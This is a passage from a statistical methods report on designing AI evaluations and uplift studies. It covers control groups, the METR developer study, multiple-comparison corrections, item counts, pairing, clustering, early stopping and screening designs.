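Recruiting participants is expensive, so a team may want to use them again. In SIMPLIFY, about 58% of the people on both drugs joined the other substudy after finishing their first. Wan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Longitudinal Patient Histories and Re-enrollment in Master Protocol Trials*, show that randomising people again when they return keeps the comparison valid, even if they differ from the people who don't return. The result is then the extra effect of the second treatment, averaged over whatever people received first.

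Returning participants should serve as controls for other returning participants. If practice helps, comparing experienced controls with newcomers in an AI group would underestimate the uplift. Each substudy also needs different tasks, since people retain what they learned in earlier ones.

The analysis also has to account for the correlation between two results from the same person. If 100 people each serve as controls in two substudies and their results correlate at 0.5, the 200 results contain about as much information as 133 independent ones. Treating them as 200 independent results would make the average look too precise. If each person instead serves once as a control and once with AI, the correlation makes the estimated difference between the groups more precise than a standard formula would indicate. Wan and colleagues provide standard errors that cover both cases by treating each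 person's results as a cluster.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's study of software developers had a problem that better monitoring could not solve. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, including ten from the first. Developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

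By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

The estimates now showed returning developers taking 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers taking 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected AI to help most.

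Holding back a task before randomisation limits what the comparison applies to, but doesn't bias it for the remaining tasks. Dropping a task afterwards is more damaging because it can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the estimated average time without AI would be too short and the estimated benefit of AI too small. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

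METR is considering six alternatives: shorter and possibly better-paid experiments, observational data, questionnaires, fixed tasks, automated evaluations, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding back the tasks that AI does best, but developers could still refuse to join. Assigning each developer to a single condition would make refusal more likely, since some would lose AI for the entire study, and would reduce statistical power. Shorter experiments with better pay seem the most promising way to keep a real control group, because developers would give up AI for less time and earn more for doing so.

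A team could instead use last year's AI system as the control. Recruitment would be easier because nobody would have to work without AI. But the study would measure only the improvement since last year. To estimate the total effect of AI, the team would have to add the benefit measured last year, which would be correct only if the old system still helped people as much as it did then. That would not be true if people had since become better at using AI or worse at working without it.

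### Reusing, rerunning and dropping controls

Rerunning a few items as a spot check may not show whether old control scores are still valid. Suppose the released version gets a different result on 8% of items from one run to the next by chance. If it scores the same overall on a rerun of 100 items, the 90% interval for the change in its score still runs from about −4.7 to 4.7 points. A change of 4.7 points would be almost as large as candidate A's lead. Rerunning all 400 items narrows the interval to 2.3 points either side, but the team then has a complete new set of control answers and no longer needs the old ones.

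For automated tests, the sensible default is to rerun the control unless the team can show from its records that the conditions have not changed. In tests with human participants, rerunning the control means recruiting a new group, so a team may keep older results for planning and secondary analyses.

| Situation | What to do with the control |
|---|---|
| Same model, items and frozen harness, with no internet access | Reuse the stored answers |
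| New grader, corrected answer key or new statistical analysis | Reuse the answers, but score or analyse all models again |
| Some items added or reworded | Reuse results on unchanged items and rerun the control on the others |
| New harness, prompts, tools or time limits | Rerun |
| Tasks that use live websites, or a model that its provider can update | Rerun alongside each group of candidates |
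| Items that one of the models has trained on | Drop the items for every model |
| Human control group from an earlier period | Drop it from the main comparison |
| Human control group with widespread, unmeasured AI use | Drop it as a no-AI control |
| Another organisation's published score | Drop it from significance tests and report it only as background |
| Control model that its provider has withdrawn | Drop it for new candidates |

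A team usually learns in advance that a provider will withdraw a model. It can use the remaining time to run both the old control and its replacement on every evaluation in the same harness. The team can then use the measured gap between the two controls to compare old results with new ones, but these comparisons include the error from both controls and assume that the gap would stay the same under later conditions.

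## What adjustment costs in test items and missed effects

Once a team has a fair control, it has to decide how many items to run. If it corrects for multiple comparisons, it needs more items to find the same differences, or it finds fewer differences with the items it has. The five positions disagree partly about whether correction is worth the extra items or missed differences.

### How the price grows with the number of tests

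In Miller's formula for the number of items, the significance level appears only in z₁, which is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. A Bonferroni correction for m tests lowers the level to 0.05/m and raises z₁ to a larger value, z_m. The variance and the smallest difference worth detecting stay the same, so they cancel when we divide the corrected number of items by the uncorrected one. For 80% power, this leaves

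ratio = (z_m + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)²

For 20 tests, z_m is 3.02 and the ratio is 1.9. If the team keeps its original number of items, an effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time still lies 2.80 standard errors from zero. The corrected test detects it only if the estimate exceeds 3.02 standard errors, which happens less than half the time.

| Tests | p-value limit | z_m | Items for 80% power, relative to one test | Power with the original items |
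|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.58 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 3.02 | 1.9 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.48 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 4.06 | 3.1 | 10% |

Lazzeroni and Ray (2012), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power*, derived this ratio for genetics, where one study may run a million tests. The ratio grows slowly because the tails of the normal distribution shrink roughly in proportion to exp(−z²/2). A small increase in z therefore makes false positives much rarer, and z² grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, m. Their rule of thumb for 80% power is a ratio of 1 + 0.68 × log₁₀(m). Going from one test to ten takes 70% more subjects, while going from one million to ten million takes 13% more.

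Most of the increase in required items comes with the first few tests. Adding a second test raises the number of items by 21%, while doubling a family from 20 tests to 40 raises it by only 11%. Whether a family has 15 or 20 members changes the number by only about 5%, but whether a comparison stands alone or belongs to a family of five matters a lot.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires fewer test items when many differences are real. If half the results are positive, its p-value threshold is about 0.025, and a test needs only 1.2 times as many items as it would without adjustment. If just one of 20 differences is real, a test needs about as many items as under Bonferroni. The all-clear rule for hazards leaves every test at the 5% level, but each test then needs more than the usual power.

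### Pairing in the 20-comparison example

Suppose two models score about 70% and the team wants to detect a difference of five points. The variance of one model's result on an item is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The difference between two models has a variance of 0.42 if they answer separate items, and half that if they answer the same items and their results correlate at 0.5. For 80% power, each evaluation needs:

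| | Separate items | Same items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 1,320 | 660 |
| Bonferroni for 20 tests | 2,510 | 1,255 |

Over 20 tests, pairing saves roughly as many items as correction adds. A team that does both needs 1,255 items, slightly fewer than the 1,320 it would need if it did neither. However, a team that already pairs its comparisons already has this saving, so adding correction means it needs 1.9 times as many items as before.

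Pairing fully offsets the extra test items that correction requires only if the correlation between two models' item scores is at least 1 − 1/ratio, where the ratio is the number of items needed with correction divided by the number needed without it. This threshold is 0.33 for five tests, 0.47 for 20 and 0.58 for 100. In Mandujano Reyes's data on six small models from several developers, the standard error of a difference was 1.28 points with pairing and about 1.6 without it. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.36, which is enough for five tests but not for 20. Scores from checkpoints of one training run would probably be more correlated.

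In Miller's illustration, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, but the correct figure is about 730. The calculation understates the benefit of pairing because it reduces the variance by only a third, while the paper's formula gives a reduction of one half at the assumed correlation of 0.5.

The 400 items in the example are too few with or without correction. A paired test detects a true five-point difference 59% of the time without correction and 20% with it. An unpaired test detects it 34% of the time without correction and 7% with it. After correction for 20 tests, 400 items are worth about as much as 210 in a single test. A team with evaluations this small should address the shortage of items before debating the correction.

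### When a team can't get more items

For short questions with automatic scoring, doubling the number of items may cost very little. Short agent tasks can also be affordable. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

Long agent tasks are far more expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks in a computer terminal. A run cost $48 on average, $68 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $397 with GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use list prices and leave out providers' discounts for text they have already processed, so real bills may be lower. Costs also vary between benchmarks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on long AI research tasks, reports average costs of $90 a task for Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5.

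At $48 a run, testing six models on 660 tasks would cost about $190,000. Correcting for 20 comparisons would raise this to about $365,000 for a single evaluation. At Astra's price, these costs would be about $1.6 million and $3 million.

Even a well-funded team would have trouble finding 1,255 such tasks. With 77 tasks, pass rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, a paired test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 16 points, or 22 points after correction for 20 tests. The top two models on this benchmark, Astra and Sol, passed 37 and 32 of the 77 tasks, where a pass means earning at least 95% of the available credit. Even if Astra had passed every task that Sol passed, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.0625, so the difference would not be significant even without correction.

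Writing new tasks by hand is slow because each needs a plausible project, a working solution, hidden tests and a detailed scoring scheme. Li and colleagues partly automated the work by showing the agent examples of what working scientific and engineering software does and asking it to rebuild the software. Thirty of the 77 tasks came from this process. Astra's lead came almost entirely from those 30, and Sol was slightly ahead on the other 47. Adding generated tasks to gain statistical power may therefore also change what the evaluation measures.

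In uplift studies, adjustment requires more participants rather than more test items. If 10% of participants succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it, a single comparison needs about 97 people per group. A study of five AI systems with one control group of equal size then needs about 580 people, or 865 with a Bonferroni correction. Pairing rarely helps, since most people can't do the same task both with and without AI. Geneticists who study rare diseases have the same problem. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* concludes that Bonferroni becomes overly conservative when researchers can't gather many cases, because they then miss too many real effects.

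### Items that come in groups

An evaluation can also have fewer useful items than its size suggests. If several questions concern one passage of text, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The effective number of items is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. To find it, a team divides the actual number by the square of the ratio between the correct standard error and the naive one. For three evaluations that Miller examined, this gives:

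| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (translated maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

Grouping can therefore increase the number of questions needed far more than correction does. DROP needs about 9.3 times as many questions as it would if they were independent, while Lazzeroni and Ray put the ratio for a Bonferroni correction over a trillion tests at 8.9. These figures apply to one model's score. In a paired comparison, the increase may be smaller because some of the difficulty that questions in a group share cancels out. The team should calculate it from the score differences on each item.

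For planning, a useful approximation is

effective number = n / (1 + (c − 1) × r)

where c is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between items in the same group. With 400 items in groups of five and r = 0.3, the effective number is about 182. Writing five more questions about each passage raises it to only 216, but spending the same effort on new passages raises it to 364. A team that wants more power should therefore add new passages, codebases or scenarios before it adds questions about the ones it has.

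### Ways to lower the price

The table shows how much several measures would save. Unless noted otherwise, the baseline is five-point differences, paired items and a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

| Measure | Saving | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Four primary tests instead of 20 | 940 items per evaluation instead of 1,255 | Firm claims about the other 16 |
| Fixed order of testing | 660 items per evaluation | Every test after the first failure |
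| Larger control group, five AI systems | 13% fewer participants | Precision between AI systems |
| One early look, cautious limit | 10% fewer items on average for one test, 3% with 20 | A little power, or a few more items |
| Screen, then confirm on new items | 20% fewer answers | Time, and 24% more items to write |

Choosing fewer primary tests is the simplest of these options and usually the best place to start. The team can still run the other 16 comparisons and report them as exploratory. If one of them shows a worrying regression, the team should repeat that comparison on new items, which it would probably have done anyway.

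Testing in a fixed order makes differences later in the list harder to find, because each test counts only if every earlier one succeeded. Suppose a team has four real differences to find, in independent tests that each have 80% power at the 5% level. It finds the first difference 80% of the time, the second 64%, the third 51% and the fourth 41%, an average of 59%. With the same items, a Bonferroni correction for four tests would find each difference 62% of the time. The fixed order is therefore better only if the team cares much more about the tests at the top of the list.

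In studies with people, a larger control group helps more when the significance level is strict. With five AI systems, the √m rule raises power from 80% to 85% for a single uncorrected comparison, and from 59% to 66% for a comparison corrected for five tests. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, found the same pattern in genetics. The usual advice that having more than four controls per case helps little is based on a 5% level, and extra controls add more power at the much stricter levels geneticists use.

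Automated evaluations can also let every model attempt each item several times. In Miller's illustration, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items. If two models' chances also correlate at 0.5, three attempts each would cut the variance of their difference by about 53%, more than enough to offset the correction for 20 tests. This triples the cost of running the models but requires no new items. Repeated attempts would help very little on a benchmark where each model gets the same result on a task almost every time.

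#### Stopping early

Stopping early requires a separate correction for checking the results more than once. A common method, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, sets a very strict p-value limit at first. With one check halfway through and one at the end, the limits are about 0.005 and 0.048. A team that starts with 660 items needs about five more to keep 80% power. On average, it will use 10% fewer items if the true difference is five points and 44% fewer if it is ten points.

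Correction for multiple comparisons makes stopping early less likely. With 20 tests, the p-value threshold for stopping halfway drops to about 0.00002, and a true five-point difference would meet it only 6% of the time. Early stopping then saves test items mostly when the difference is much larger than the team planned for.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed agent benchmarks to see how soon a partial run would agree with the full run on which of two systems was better. The standard was at most 5% wrong answers in each direction, with up to a quarter of comparisons left undecided. Meeting this standard took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, which tests agents that use apps, and 25% on tau-bench, which tests conversations with customers. It took 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and even 95% was not enough on the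 related SWE-bench Lite. The study treats the full benchmark result as correct, although that result is also uncertain, and does not provide a formal stopping rule. Still, its findings are a good reason not to assume that savings on one benchmark will carry over to another.

A team can also shorten each run instead of reducing the number of items. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts, before an agent finishes, whether it will succeed. In tests on three benchmarks, the method used fewer steps and largely preserved the agents' success rates and rankings. The danger is that a new candidate may behave differently from the agents used to train the predictor.

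A shorter time limit is riskier. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the successes, but stopping there would have changed the ranking because the remaining successes were spread unevenly across models. Tencent's hy4 would have come ninth after one hour but came fourth after three.

Changing the harness may save more than any of these methods. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups. But a cheaper setup may make a model look less capable, which is a serious drawback in a hazard evaluation.

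#### Screening and confirming

In the 20-comparison example, the team could screen all six models on 552 items per evaluation and flag every comparison with a p-value below 20%. It would then retest the flagged comparisons on 1,007 new items, using a one-sided 1.25% level in the direction observed in the screen. A comparison with no true difference passes both stages 0.25% of the time (20% × 1.25%), the same rate as under Bonferroni. A comparison with a true five-point difference passes both about 80% of the time.

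If four of the 20 differences are real, one on each evaluation, screening takes about 24,000 answers on average, compared with 30,100 for a single round, but it requires 1,559 items per evaluation instead of 1,255. Screening is therefore a good choice when running a model is the main expense, as with long agent tasks that a program can generate, but not when experts have to write every item.

### The cost of errors and the number of real effects

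Whether correction is worth its price depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how many differences are real. Suppose r of the 20 comparisons have a true difference of five points and the rest have none. At 660 paired items, Bonferroni lowers the chance of a false finding in each of the other 20 − r comparisons from 5% to 0.25%, and lowers power from 80% to 41%. On average, it therefore prevents 0.0475 × (20 − r) false findings and causes 0.39 × r more missed differences. Dividing the second number by the first shows how many times as costly a false finding has to be as a missed difference before correction pays:

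| Real differences among 20 | 660 items | 1,255 items | 2,510 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

With 400 items, the figures are almost the same as in the first column. A developer who announces improvements to customers may well think a false claim is more than twice as bad as a missed improvement, and should then correct for multiple comparisons if it expects four or fewer real differences. If a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 0.01, and correction is almost never worthwhile.

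A team can best estimate the number of real differences from earlier batteries, by counting how many past findings held up on new items and allowing for the differences it missed. The current battery's p-values also give a rough estimate. When a null hypothesis is true, the p-value exceeds 0.5 half the time, so twice the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of true null hypotheses. In the earlier table of ten safety comparisons, two p-values were above 0.5, which suggests four true null hypotheses and six real differences. With only ten tests, this estimate could easily be wrong by several.

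The consequences are harder to estimate, especially for a missed hazard that nobody has yet seen cause harm. But a team only needs to judge which side of the threshold it is on. If it can't decide and new items are easy to get, it can run more of them. With 2,510 paired items, correction for 20 tests still leaves more than 99% power to detect a five-point difference, so the decision matters very little.
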